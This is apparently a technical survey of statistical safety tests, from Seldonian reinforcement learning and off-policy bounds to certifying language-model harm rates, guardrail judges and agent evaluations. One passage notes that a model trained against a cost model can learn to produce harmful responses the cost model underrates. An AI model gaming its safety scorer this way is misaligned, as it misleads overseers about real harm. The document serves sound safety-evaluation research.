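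### The three bounds in policy improvement

In a second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) built an algorithm that uses a fifth of the data to search for a better policy and the rest to run a safety test. They compared three lower bounds: the truncated bound, Student's t, and the BCa bootstrap, which corrects the percentile bootstrap for bias and skewness. They called the algorithm "safe" with the truncated bound and "semi-safe" with the other two, terms that later became "Seldonian" and "quasi-Seldonian".

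The required performance was an estimate of the old policy's performance, with δ = 0.05. On Mountain Car, the algorithm with the truncated bound improved the policy with 900 recorded attempts, or 400 when it used cross-validation to limit how far the candidate could depart from the old policy. The bootstrap needed as few as 50 attempts, and Student's t fell between the two. With 5,000 attempts, all three found an optimal policy.

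The algorithm rarely returned a policy worse than required. Its error rate on Mountain Car was below 0.6% with every bound, and it made no errors on a small grid navigation problem or on a simulation of online advertising based on a company's real data. However, the advertising results average only ten trials. Even if ten independent trials contain no errors, the true share of trials with an error could still be as high as 26% under the exact binomial bound.

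In these trials, the version of the algorithm tested collected new data with each improved policy and reused safety data from earlier rounds. Those data had already influenced which policies it tried later, so even the truncated bound lost its strict guarantee after the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected this effect to be small compared with how conservative the truncated bound is. Even without this reuse, the chance of an error grows with the number of rounds. The paper put the probability of at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ.

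### Why skew protects a lower bound

Right skew makes Student's t fail too often as an upper bound on harm, but less often as a lower bound on performance. If a sample misses the rare large scores, its average is too low, which lowers the bound and makes it safer. If the sample contains several of them, its average is too high, but its standard deviation is also large, and the resulting wide margin keeps the lower bound from rising much above the true average.

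Thomas and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated scores from a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1.4. They computed each 95% lower bound 100,000 times at sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. Student's bound exceeded it in fewer than 5% of trials at small sample sizes, and the rate approached 5% as the sample grew. The bootstrap bound's rate stayed close to 5% throughout. The Edgeworth formula predicts an error rate of about 1.5% for Student's lower bound at n = 20. If lower scores were better and the tester needed an upper bound, the predicted rate would be 8.5%.

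Real importance weights are much more skewed than the gamma distribution. In the Mountain Car data, the largest score was over 1,600 times the average, which would almost never happen with this gamma distribution. With stronger skew, Student's lower bound can stay too low even in much larger samples, so a good policy may fail the test. The bootstrap partly fixes this by correcting for the skew, but it offers no guarantee.

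These results therefore don't show that Student's t is safe for limiting harm. Recording harm as a negative reward doesn't help, because large weights then produce large negative scores. These scores are skewed to the left, so the lower bound on the reward fails too often, just as the upper bound on harm would.

### The simulated diabetes experiment

The diabetes experiment in the 2019 *Science* paper has scores of this kind. Thomas and colleagues simulated an adult with type 1 diabetes who eats three meals of random size each day. Before each meal, a formula calculates the insulin dose from the patient's blood sugar and the carbohydrates in the meal. The formula has two adjustable settings, and a doctor specifies an initial range for each. Settings that make the doses too large can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

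The old policy picks a random pair of settings from the doctor's range each morning and uses it all day. The algorithm considers 27 new policies, each of which picks from a region covering a quarter of that range. Because each day involves only one random choice, it has a single weight instead of a product of three. The algorithm discards the days whose settings lie outside the new policy's region and weights the rest equally, so the weights add no skew. It also uses an approximate model of the patient to reduce the variance of the estimates.

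The user required that the new policy not increase low blood sugar, with severe episodes counted much more heavily than mild ones. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials with δ = 0.05 and up to a year of data. The algorithm began to return new policies after about one month of data and always returned one after about five months. No returned policy increased low blood sugar. A standard algorithm that chose the policy with the best estimated overall performance often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, even though its performance measure also penalised low blood sugar.

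Like the regression algorithms in the same paper, this one is quasi-Seldonian because it used Student's t bound. The researchers chose this bound because they had found in their 2015 work that guaranteed bounds often need a lot of data.

That concern is justified here. A day's harm score could in principle reach 7.2, if blood sugar were zero all day, while the old policy's average was at most about 0.11. The algorithm divides δ among 28 bounds, one for each new policy and one for the old. At that confidence level, a guaranteed bound based on the full range would fall below the old policy's average only after about 400 days in a candidate's region without any low blood sugar. Since only a quarter of days fall in each region, that would take more than four years of records. A doctor could justify a much lower maximum score, which would reduce the number of days needed in proportion.

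As in the paper's other experiments, a low failure rate is weak evidence that the bound is valid. After one month, each candidate's estimate uses only seven or eight days of data, which could easily miss a rare severe episode. Without the approximate model, some returned policies increased low blood sugar, though in well under 5% of trials. The algorithm also often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the user's constraint did not cover.

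### Why *Multi-Objective SPIBB* used the t-test

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, require a new policy to do at least as well as the old one on each of several measures. One of their algorithms uses importance sampling and a safety test for each measure. They tried both the truncated bound and Student's t, found that the truncated bound gave "very conservative" solutions, and used Student's t in all their experiments. They acknowledge that its normality assumption is "technically false" and that the failure rate could in theory exceed the user's limit, but consider this unlikely in practice.

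Setting the threshold c to 0.5 may have made the truncated bound look worse than necessary, because a lower bound on truncated scores can never exceed c. If performance runs from 0 to 1 and the old policy averages more than 0.5, no new policy can pass. In 2015, Thomas and his co-authors chose the threshold from data and required it to be at least 1.

Satija and colleagues tested the t-based algorithm on 100 random grid worlds where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding pits. With δ = 0.1 and between 10 and 2,000 recorded attempts, the algorithm's average failure rate stayed below 10%. These averages combine 12 settings that differ in the quality of the old policy and the user's priorities, so the rate in any one setting could be higher. They also applied the algorithm to hospital records of patients with sepsis. The true performance of a new policy is unknown there, so they had to judge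 the results with further off-policy estimates.

In the grid worlds with fixed settings, the algorithm used a *doubly robust* estimator instead of plain importance sampling. This estimator predicts outcomes with a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. When the model is good, the weights multiply small errors, so the estimate varies much less. The estimate is unbiased even with a poor model, as long as the tester knows the old policy's probabilities and fits the model on separate data.

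### Recent methods

Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared the truncated bound with Student's t for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. With doubly robust estimates, Student's t needed less data in all three test problems. In a two-player version of blackjack, however, when the data set was very small, Student's t occasionally approved policies that broke the user's limit, and the truncated bound did not. Both bounds needed about 5,000 recorded games before they regularly approved a policy. With 10,000 games, the algorithm returned either an acceptable policy or none.

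Doubly robust estimates can be negative, because the model's errors can go in either direction. The scores may then lack the right skew that protects Student's lower bound. The truncated bound requires non-negative scores, so Zorzi and colleagues add a large enough constant to every score and then subtract it from the bound.

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial records by training a generative model on real ones and simulating what would happen under the new policy. One of its methods estimates average performance from the simulated records and uses the real ones to correct the bias. The paper's intervals covered the true performance in simulations of inventory management, robotics and sepsis treatment, and were at least as narrow as those from real data alone. The proofs guarantee the stated coverage only in the limit of large samples, or to within a small error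 for finite samples, so a user who needs an interval that misses the true value with probability strictly at most δ would have to account for that error.

Other researchers change how the estimate treats large weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the truncated bound as a "safety certificate" that is valid only if the tester fixes the threshold independently of the evaluation data. It also describes a newer method that shrinks large weights logarithmically instead of cutting them off. That method's bounds remain valid when the tester uses the same data to choose among policies.

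*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the known range with a weaker assumption, a limit on the average of the weighted reward raised to some power between 1 and 2. Individual rewards can therefore be arbitrarily large. A sample can't confirm such a limit for ordinary costs, but in off-policy evaluation the tester knows both policies and can sometimes calculate the limit. In the clinic's one-decision example, where harm is at most 1, the average squared score can't exceed 2.78. With ten decisions, the same calculation gives a limit of about 27,000.

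## Safety checks on language models

Testers can try a language model on held-out prompts without putting anyone at risk, because nobody acts on the answers. Generating a few thousand more answers is also easy. Scoring them is harder, because no instrument measures harm in text the way a meter measures blood sugar. High-Confidence RLHF, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, uses a second neural network to score the answers and applies the safety test to those scores.

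### How High-Confidence RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chat models. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. High-Confidence RLHF builds on *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm.

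The cost model C learns from pairs in which a person has marked the more harmful response. It follows the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which a person judges response y more harmful than response z with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(C(y) − C(z)))).

Training adjusts C to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. The user then sets a limit τ on the average cost of the language model's responses, so g is the true average cost minus τ.

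To find a candidate, the algorithm maximises the reward under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

(average cost) + K · (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ.

For B responses in a training batch and n in the safety test, K is 4t/√B + 2t′/√n, where t and t′ are Student's multipliers for the two sample sizes. The second term is twice the margin of the safety test. The first term allows for the noise in small batches and for the many models that training tries. With δ = 0.1, n = 4,000 and a batch of 128, K is about 0.50. Training therefore aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, while the safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

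The safety test then applies Student's upper bound to the costs of the candidate's answers to held-out prompts. The published pseudocode compares the bound on the raw costs with zero, which is correct only when τ is zero. Subtracting τ from each cost before computing the bound corrects this.

### Normal scores or bounded scores

The method's theorem assumes that the cost scores are normally distributed. The central limit theorem can't replace this assumption, because the average of independent scores is exactly normal only if every score is. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian in the terminology of Thomas and colleagues, although Chittepu and colleagues describe its guarantee as Seldonian.

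With 4,000 responses, the approximation may still be good. If the costs have a skewness of 2, the t bound's failure rate under the Edgeworth formula is 10.4%, compared with the 10% the user requested. With a skewness of about 5, the rate would be about 11%.

Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as the alternative, which requires costs with a known range. A cost model can usually output any number, but a developer can design one with a fixed range. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost model whose final step converts every score to a number between 0 and 1.

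A guarantee would then require little extra data. Suppose the developer restricts costs to between −20 and 20, and the costs have a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 responses and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.68 for Hoeffding's bound, about 0.11 for Gaffke's and 0.10 for Student's.

### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They ran the algorithm 30 times, each time on 1,000 training points resampled from their data, and measured the average cost of the returned models on a large held-out set. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none had an average cost above the limit on the held-out set.

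With no failures in 30 trials, the exact binomial bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), so the failure rate is at most 9.5% with 95% confidence. This is just below the 10% the user allowed, but after only 28 failure-free trials the bound would have been above 10%. The bound applies only to repeated draws from the data set that the researchers resampled, which may differ from the wider population of prompts.

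These trials don't show whether a t bound fails more often than a guaranteed one, because all 30 candidates were within the limit. Any rule for accepting or rejecting them would have had no failures, even one that accepted every candidate untested. As in the hiring experiment, the first stage makes this outcome likely by steering candidates away from the limit.

A researcher could test the bound directly without further training. They could score 100,000 responses from one model, treat the average score as the true cost, and set the limit just below it, so that the model breaks the limit. Running the t test on thousands of samples of 4,000 drawn from these scores would then show how often it wrongly passes the model.

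In a second experiment, with the larger model Llama3.2-3B, the researchers trained on 72,000 samples and kept 4,000 for the safety test. They ran one trial at each of the limits 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. High-Confidence RLHF produced a model within the limit every time, whereas Safe RLHF, which has neither the pessimistic constraint nor the safety test, exceeded the two strictest limits. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that single trials can't establish a failure rate. Even if all five trials counted as repeats of one experiment, High-Confidence RLHF's failure rate could be as high as 45%.

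### Average cost and rare harm

A limit on average cost lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. For example, if 80% of responses have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 15, the average is −1, which is below a limit of zero.

Limiting average harm may be acceptable when harms are common and mild, such as a condescending tone or slightly biased wording, because the total matters more than any single response. A sample of 4,000 contains plenty of such cases, so the t bound's actual confidence should also be close to its stated level. Limiting the average is a poor way to prevent leaks of private data or help with building a weapon, since thousands of harmless answers don't make up for one of these.

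Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, criticise expected-cost constraints for missing rare catastrophic harms. They point out that a medical system may need to avoid almost all harmful output, while a general assistant can tolerate more. Their method compares the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model and lets the user give more weight to the worst responses. One measure that does this is conditional value at risk, the average cost of, say, the worst 1% of responses. The method changes the training objective, but a tester who wanted a guarantee would still need a confidence bound on the chosen measure. That bound would depend on less data, because the worst 1% of 4,000 responses is only 40.

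For a severe harm, the user can instead limit how often it occurs, but this brings back the small-sample problem. Suppose the limit is one harmful response in 1,000 and δ is 0.1. With 4,000 responses, a model passes the t test if at most two are harmful, so a model at the limit passes 24% of the time. The exact binomial test allows only one harmful response, so a model at the limit passes 9% of the time.

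After 4,000 harmless responses, even the exact bound limits the harm rate only to 0.075% with 95% confidence. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still produce about 750 harmful responses daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million responses, all harmless.

### Cost scores and real harm

A confidence bound on average cost applies to the cost model's scores. The average real harm equals the average score plus the average amount by which the cost model underestimates harm. Testing more responses reduces uncertainty about the average score but does not show how much the cost model underestimates harm.

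In High-Confidence RLHF, even the meaning of a zero cost is uncertain. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the human judgements equally well. *Safe RLHF* addresses this by also training on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, comparing each labelled response with an imaginary one on the boundary between the two, whose cost is zero. Chittepu and colleagues leave out this part of the training but still treat costs above zero as harmful in their main comparisons. A user who wants τ to correspond to a level of harm would have to check the costs against human judgements.

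The labels don't fully solve the problem. Pandit and colleagues note that k responses to a prompt give k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A safe response may then get a positive cost only because people compared it with safer ones. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords. It gave an unsafe score to a reply that told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith.

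Pandit and colleagues had experts review 1,000 responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of them safe, and the experts judged 8 of those (8.5%) unsafe, with an exact 95% upper bound of 14.8%. It also rated many harmless responses unsafe. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model rated 786 of the same responses safe, and the experts judged 72 of those (9.2%) unsafe. On responses from their own language model, it rated 898 safe, and the experts judged 56 of those (6.2%) unsafe. These numbers come from the developers of a competing cost model, who counted any content with a possible malicious use as unsafe.

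Errors of this size would far exceed a strict limit. If a safety test showed that a cost model flags at most 1% of responses, but 6.2% of the unflagged ones were unsafe, the true rate of unsafe responses could be about 7%.

Training can also widen the gap. The candidate learns to produce responses with low costs, which it can do by producing harmful responses whose harm the cost model underrates. The safety test uses the same cost model, so it would miss these too. A cost model that is accurate on an earlier model's responses may therefore be less accurate on the candidate's.

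Chittepu and colleagues used a separate language model, gpt-4o-mini, to compare their method, High-Confidence RLHF, with Safe RLHF on 100 unseen prompts. It rated the High-Confidence RLHF response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This suggests a modest improvement over Safe RLHF but doesn't show that either model's harm is below a particular level.

People could instead label a sample of the candidate's held-out responses as harmful or harmless, and the tester could apply the exact bound to those labels. Human labels contain mistakes too, but the bound would then apply to human judgements rather than a network's predictions of them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach during training. Its algorithm computes confidence bounds from people's judgements of whether responses are harmless,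 without a learned reward model.

### Conformal Policy Control and expected risk

*Conformal Policy Control* also limits an average loss, but with a different kind of guarantee. The user starts with a policy known to be safe, such as the model in use, and an untested optimised policy. The method combines them by giving each response a probability proportional to the smaller of its probability under the optimised policy and β times its probability under the safe one. The result is the safe policy when β is small and the optimised policy when β is large.

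To choose β, the method reweights past data as in off-policy evaluation and estimates the loss at each value. It adds an imaginary case with the largest possible loss, B, then raises β step by step for as long as the weighted average loss stays at or below the user's limit α. The theorem states that the expected loss of the next response is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here ε bounds the average relative change in the chosen β when one data point changes. With a risk limit of 1% and a largest loss of 1, an ε of 0.01 nearly doubles the permitted risk. The theorem requires that the safe policy's expected loss be at most α and that every loss lie between 0 and B. It also assumes exact weights, which the researchers had to approximate.

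The expected loss is an average over both the next response and the data used to choose β. A test of one fixed model shows how a bound on this average differs from a high-probability guarantee. Suppose the model passes if (harmful cases + 1)/(n + 1) is at most 1% on n test cases, and is otherwise replaced by a fallback that never causes harm. If the model passes and the next case is harmful, at most 1% of all n + 1 cases are harmful. Each case was equally likely to come last, so the probability that the model passes and then causes harm in the next case is at most 1%.

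This test limits the expected harm to users, which depends on both how often a harmful model passes and how harmful it is. It passes a model after 99 harmless cases in a row, compared with 299 for the exact bound. But a model with a harm rate of 1% produces 99 harmless cases in a row 37% of the time, so the test doesn't limit false passes to 5%.

An expected-risk guarantee and a high-probability guarantee do not imply each other. An expected harm rate of 1% allows one run in twenty to return a model that causes harm in 20% of cases, if the other runs cause none. A high-probability guarantee with a 1% limit and δ = 0.05 allows one run in twenty to return a model that always causes harm, which could raise the expected rate to almost 6%. An expected-risk guarantee may suit a team that recalibrates a system every day and cares about the average over many days. A company that releases one model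 to millions of users depends on a single run, so it has more reason to want a high-probability guarantee.

The researchers compared the two kinds of guarantee on medical question answering. They split answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among the rest. Their expected-risk method kept this share at or below the target on average over 25 random splits of the data. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, a high-probability method, and often many more. They attribute the difference to the caution that a high-probability guarantee requires. This experiment used a related method that adjusts the confidence threshold instead of combining two policies.

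### Exact bounds for guardrails, judges and agents

Several other projects from 2026 score outcomes as yes or no, and most use the Clopper–Pearson bound. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, apply it to a language model that blocks malicious requests. They write many versions of the model's instructions and compute an upper bound on the share of attacks that each version misses. They then choose the version that lets through the most harmless requests among those whose bound is within a set limit. If no version meets the limit, the method abstains.

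They test all the versions on the same data, so they divide δ by the number of versions (the Bonferroni correction). For 20 versions, a 1% limit and δ = 0.05, this only about doubles the number of attacks needed: a version that blocks every attack passes after 597, compared with 299 for a single version. A second procedure rewrites the instructions in response to earlier test results, and restricts how much information the search gets from the certification data. In experiments on four data sets, the selected instructions stayed within the limit on held-out attacks.

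*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson to limit the error rate of a language model that judges other models' answers. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of unsafe output with either the binomial distribution or a likelihood-ratio method, and divides δ among the settings it tests. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a bound that holds for all judges in a finite set at once. A developer can therefore use the certification data to choose a judge, but the bound is looser for more complex judges. The bound requires independent samples and losses between 0 and 1.

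Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a single prompt. They get an upper bound by sampling responses repeatedly and applying Clopper–Pearson. When no sampled response is harmful, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero, so they search for harmful continuations and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. This sum can't exceed the true probability, so it can prove that a model breaks a limit but not that it meets one. A classifier or a human moderator decides which responses are harmful, so the bounds apply to labelled harm, which may differ from real harm.

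Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need more care. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with several milestones, each of which the agent attempts separately in testing. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. With 97.5% confidence, the product of its four success probabilities is then at most about 0.00006, the value when each is 8.8%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this keeps the probability of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support this limit for only ten attempts. The calculation assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a milestone in real use than in the test.

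*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects that each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, which breaks the independence these bounds require. A tester can often avoid this by scoring each complete run as one case, since separate runs can be independent even when their steps are not. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for reinforcement-learning policies and uses Clopper–Pearson bounds instead of a normal approximation.

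*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether changes to an agent have made it worse, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval in its proof but the Wilson interval in practice, on the grounds that their coverage is similar. The proof does not apply to the Wilson interval, whose coverage is only approximate.

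## Assumptions that both kinds of bound share

Guaranteed bounds and Student's t bounds both require test data that were not used to choose the model, come from the population the model will be used on, and contain no false records. Nearly all the bounds also require independent test cases. Breaking one of these conditions can cause more false passes than the normal approximation does, raising even the exact bound's false-pass rate above 70%.

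### Trying again after No Solution Found

A team whose model fails the safety test will usually want to adjust it and try again. According to UMass Amherst, the next safety test must use entirely new data. Collecting that data can be expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) gives the example of medical software, where developers want to release frequent updates but large, high-quality test sets are hard to get.

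Suppose the team tests up to k candidates on the same data, learns only whether each one passes, and stops at the first pass. The team reaches a later candidate only if all the earlier ones failed, so its procedure fixes the whole list of candidates before the first test. Each candidate has at most a probability δ of a false pass. The probability of at least one false pass is at most the sum of these probabilities (the union bound), so the risk over k attempts is at most kδ. The actual risk depends on how similar the candidates are. Nearly identical models pass or fail together, which keeps the risk close to δ.

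Using new data for each attempt keeps each individual test valid, but the risk still accumulates over the series. The table shows the highest possible risk at δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number of harmless cases the exact bound needs for a 1% limit if the team divides δ in advance by the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Highest risk, same data | Highest risk, new data each time | Harmless cases needed with δ divided |
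|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 25% | 22.6% | 459 |
| 10 | 50% | 40.1% | 528 |
| 20 | 100% | 64.2% | 597 |

A team that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can allow an error of δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, and so on, since these add up to at most δ. The first attempt then requires 368 harmless cases, the second 437 and the third 505.

This calculation fails if the team learns more than pass or fail. Suppose the team also learns whether each failed test was close. The next candidate can then depend on this, so five attempts could lead to any of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 candidates. Dividing δ by 31 raises the requirement to 640 harmless cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* describes earlier methods for reusing test data that round the test results to a grid, which limits the number of possible paths in the same way.

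If the team can see the test cases, even one retry can invalidate the test. A model that causes harm in 5% of cases will cause harm in about 15 of 299 sampled cases. If the team patches only those cases, the model is certain to pass on the same data, although its true harm rate is still almost 5%.

Stephan Bongers of the Dutch research institute CWI points out that testing the same model on more cases after an inconclusive result also invalidates ordinary confidence intervals, but not betting bounds with bets fixed in advance.

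### Choosing and testing on the same data

Splitting the data also has a drawback, because a policy that looks safe on one part often fails on the other when the effects are small and the data are noisy. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses all the records both to choose a policy from a fixed list and to test it. The user names an outcome to improve and "guardrail" outcomes that may worsen by at most a set amount. If no policy passes, the method returns the existing one.

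To draw up a shortlist, the method first computes a lower confidence bound on the margin by which each policy meets the guardrails, and adds random noise to it. It shortlists the policy if the noisy bound exceeds a threshold that is also noisy. The noise ensures that changing any one of the n records changes the probability of any particular shortlist by a factor of at most e^ε, a definition of stability that comes from research on data privacy. Because the shortlist depends so little on any single record, testing the shortlisted policies on the same records is almost as good as testing them on new ones.

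To correct for the remaining dependence, the method computes its final bounds at a stricter error level than the α the user allows:

α′ = (α − d) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/d)/2) ),

where d is whichever number between 0 and α makes α′ largest. Cho and colleagues set ε to 0.1/√n, so n cancels out. For α = 10%, α′ is then about 8.1%, a small price for using the data twice. The larger saving comes from the shortlist. It holds at most ten policies, so the final bounds have to be valid for ten policies rather than for all 2,949 on the original list.

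The finite-sample version uses an empirical Bernstein bound with a union bound over policies and guardrails, so its guarantee holds for any sample size. The asymptotic version uses doubly robust estimates and a normal approximation, and narrows the margins further by accounting for correlations between the estimates.

Cho and colleagues tested both versions of SNPL on data from a technology company that wanted to choose which users should receive text messages. The new policy had to improve user retention without raising costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 records, the finite-sample version returned a new policy in 99.3% of 300 simulations. The alternatives, which either split the data or corrected for all 2,949 policies, did so in at most 34%. Neither version of SNPL returned a policy that broke a guardrail.

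The asymptotic version needs much less data. The reported improvements imply that it returned a policy about 90% of the time with 1,000 records, while the finite-sample version did so about 80% of the time with 8,000. Part of this difference may come from the empirical Bernstein bound, which is looser than Gaffke's. But a tester couldn't simply substitute Gaffke's bound, because the amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the bound.

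The normal approximation did worse when combined with data splitting. With 500 records or fewer, up to 44% of the policies that passed broke a guardrail. The user's 10% limit applies to all runs, not just those that returned a policy, so the 44% doesn't prove that the method exceeded the limit. It does show how unreliable a pass can be when few candidates pass.

SNPL can do worse than the correction over all policies. On simulated data with clearer effects and 2,500 policies, it returned a new policy only 20% of the time, compared with 54% for the correction. SNPL also still needed some separate data. The company's full data set had about 1.2 million records, and most of them had gone into building the list of policies.

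### Constraints that combine several averages

A user may set several limits, such as one on harm to men and another on harm to women. If a single candidate must meet all of them, the safety test doesn't have to divide δ among them. A model that breaks one limit can be returned only if it passes the test for that limit, and the probability of that is at most δ, however many other tests it must pass.

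The same reasoning applies to a gap that must not be too large in either direction. Thomas and colleagues halve δ in this case to avoid the multiple comparisons problem. For one candidate, halving δ is unnecessary, and it makes Hoeffding's bound require 23% more data.

A check must divide δ when one limit depends on several averages and an error in any of them could cause a false pass. In *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) designed a system for such limits. The user types a formula, and the system computes a confidence interval for each average in it, dividing δ among the intervals so that they all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. It then uses interval arithmetic to find the largest value the formula could take if every average lies within its interval.

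Take a rule that the approval rate for either sex must be at least 80% of the rate for the other. If p is the rate for women and q the rate for men, the constraint function is

g = 0.8 − min(p/q, q/p).

Suppose a model approves 46% of 1,000 women and 50% of 1,000 men in the safety data. The ratio in the sample is 0.92, well above 0.8. The formula uses an upper and a lower bound for each rate, so each of the four bounds gets an error of δ/4, or 1.25%. Hoeffding's margin is then √(ln(80)/2,000), or 4.7 percentage points. The intervals are 41.3% to 50.7% for women and 45.3% to 54.7% for men. The lowest ratio within these intervals is 0.413/0.547 = 0.756, which gives an upper bound on g of 0.044, so the model fails.

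The same model passes if the tester rearranges the constraint. The rate for women, p, is at least 80% of the rate for men, q, exactly when 0.8q − p is at most zero. This expression is a weighted sum of averages of independent scores, and Hoeffding's inequality allows scores with different ranges, so one bound covers the whole expression. With n people of each sex, the margin is √(1.64 ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where 1.64 is 1² + 0.8². In the example, 0.8q − p is −0.06 in the sample and the margin is 0.050, so the upper bound is −0.010. The check in the other direction also passes, and neither check requires a smaller δ.

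With these approval rates, Hoeffding's bound needs 1,972 people of each sex under interval arithmetic but only 683 after the rearrangement. Student's t needs about 1,130 and 310. Rearranging the constraint therefore saves more data than switching from Hoeffding's bound to Student's t, which gives up the guarantee.

Interval arithmetic is loose because it allows every average to be at its least favourable value at the same time. Giguere gives an extreme example in which one average is always the negative of the other. Their sum is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives it an interval of positive width.

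This looseness can also hide errors in an approximate bound. Giguere drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 records each from data on 5,278 people convicted of crimes and computed upper bounds for five definitions of fairness. Both the Hoeffding and the t bounds held in at least 95% of samples for every definition. Because interval arithmetic had widened the bounds, this result is only weak evidence about the coverage of the t intervals themselves.

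Dividing δ many times is riskier with Student's t than with a guaranteed bound. A formula with 25 averages may need 50 one-sided bounds, each with a 0.1% chance of error if δ is 5%. With 30 scores and a skewness of 2, the t bound's actual chance of error at that level is about 0.5%, so the total could reach 25%.

### Test cases that share a source

Benchmarks for language models often break the independence condition because they contain groups of related problems, such as variants of one question or tasks from one software project.

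Survey statisticians measure the effect with the *design effect*. If a sample contains m cases from each source, and the scores of two cases from the same source have correlation ρ, the variance of the sample average is larger than for independent cases by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of cases by this factor gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would provide an equally precise average.

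*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that generates many variants from each question template. The correlation ρ was about 0.74 for the small language model in the study. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the design effect is 7.66, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The standard deviation of the model's score was 9.2 percentage points with ten templates and 2.7 with a hundred. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained the model's score on the full benchmark only 51% of the time.

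More variants barely help. With 20 templates, doubling the number of variants from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Qiu corrected the intervals by estimating ρ from other questions and multiplying the width by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to 93%. Resampling whole templates from the evaluated set, a common alternative, reached only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ. The problem is milder on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with tasks from 12 projects. ρ was about 0.04 on that benchmark, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

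When test cases share a source, even a very cautious bound can pass an unsafe model too often. Suppose a model causes harm on either every variant of a template or none, and fails on just over 1% of templates, where the limit is 1%. If the tester runs ten variants of each of 30 templates, all 300 cases are harmless 74% of the time. The model then passes under the exact bound, although the tester asked for a false-pass rate of at most 5%. Under Hoeffding's bound, a test with 100 variants of each of 150 templates still passes the model 22% of the time, because all 15,000 cases are harmless that often.

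The simplest remedy is to treat each source as one test case. If the tester draws the sources independently at random and takes the same number of cases from each, each source's average harm is a score between 0 and 1, independent of the others. Gaffke's bound then applies, and the model passes after 299 harmless sources, however many cases each one provides. This keeps the guarantee, whereas widening the interval loses it because the tester has only an estimate of ρ.

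### A different population after release

A confidence bound describes the population the test cases came from. Suppose a medical model harms 0.5% of younger patients and 4% of older ones, and 10% of the patients in the test population are older. The overall harm rate is 0.85%, which is within a 1% limit. At a hospital where 30% of patients are older, the rate would be 1.55%. A larger sample from the test population wouldn't reveal the problem, because the bound is correct for that population.

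Giguere developed safety tests for this kind of change, which he calls *demographic shift*. He assumes that the groups change in size but that the distribution of cases within each group stays the same. A tester who knows the new sizes multiplies each score by its group's new share of the population divided by the group's old share. This is importance sampling applied to groups of people instead of actions, so the tester can apply Hoeffding's or Student's bound to the weighted scores.

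In the medical example, the weights are 0.78 for younger patients and 3 for older ones. With these weights, Hoeffding's bound requires 134,808 harmless cases instead of 14,979, and Gaffke's requires 898 instead of 299.

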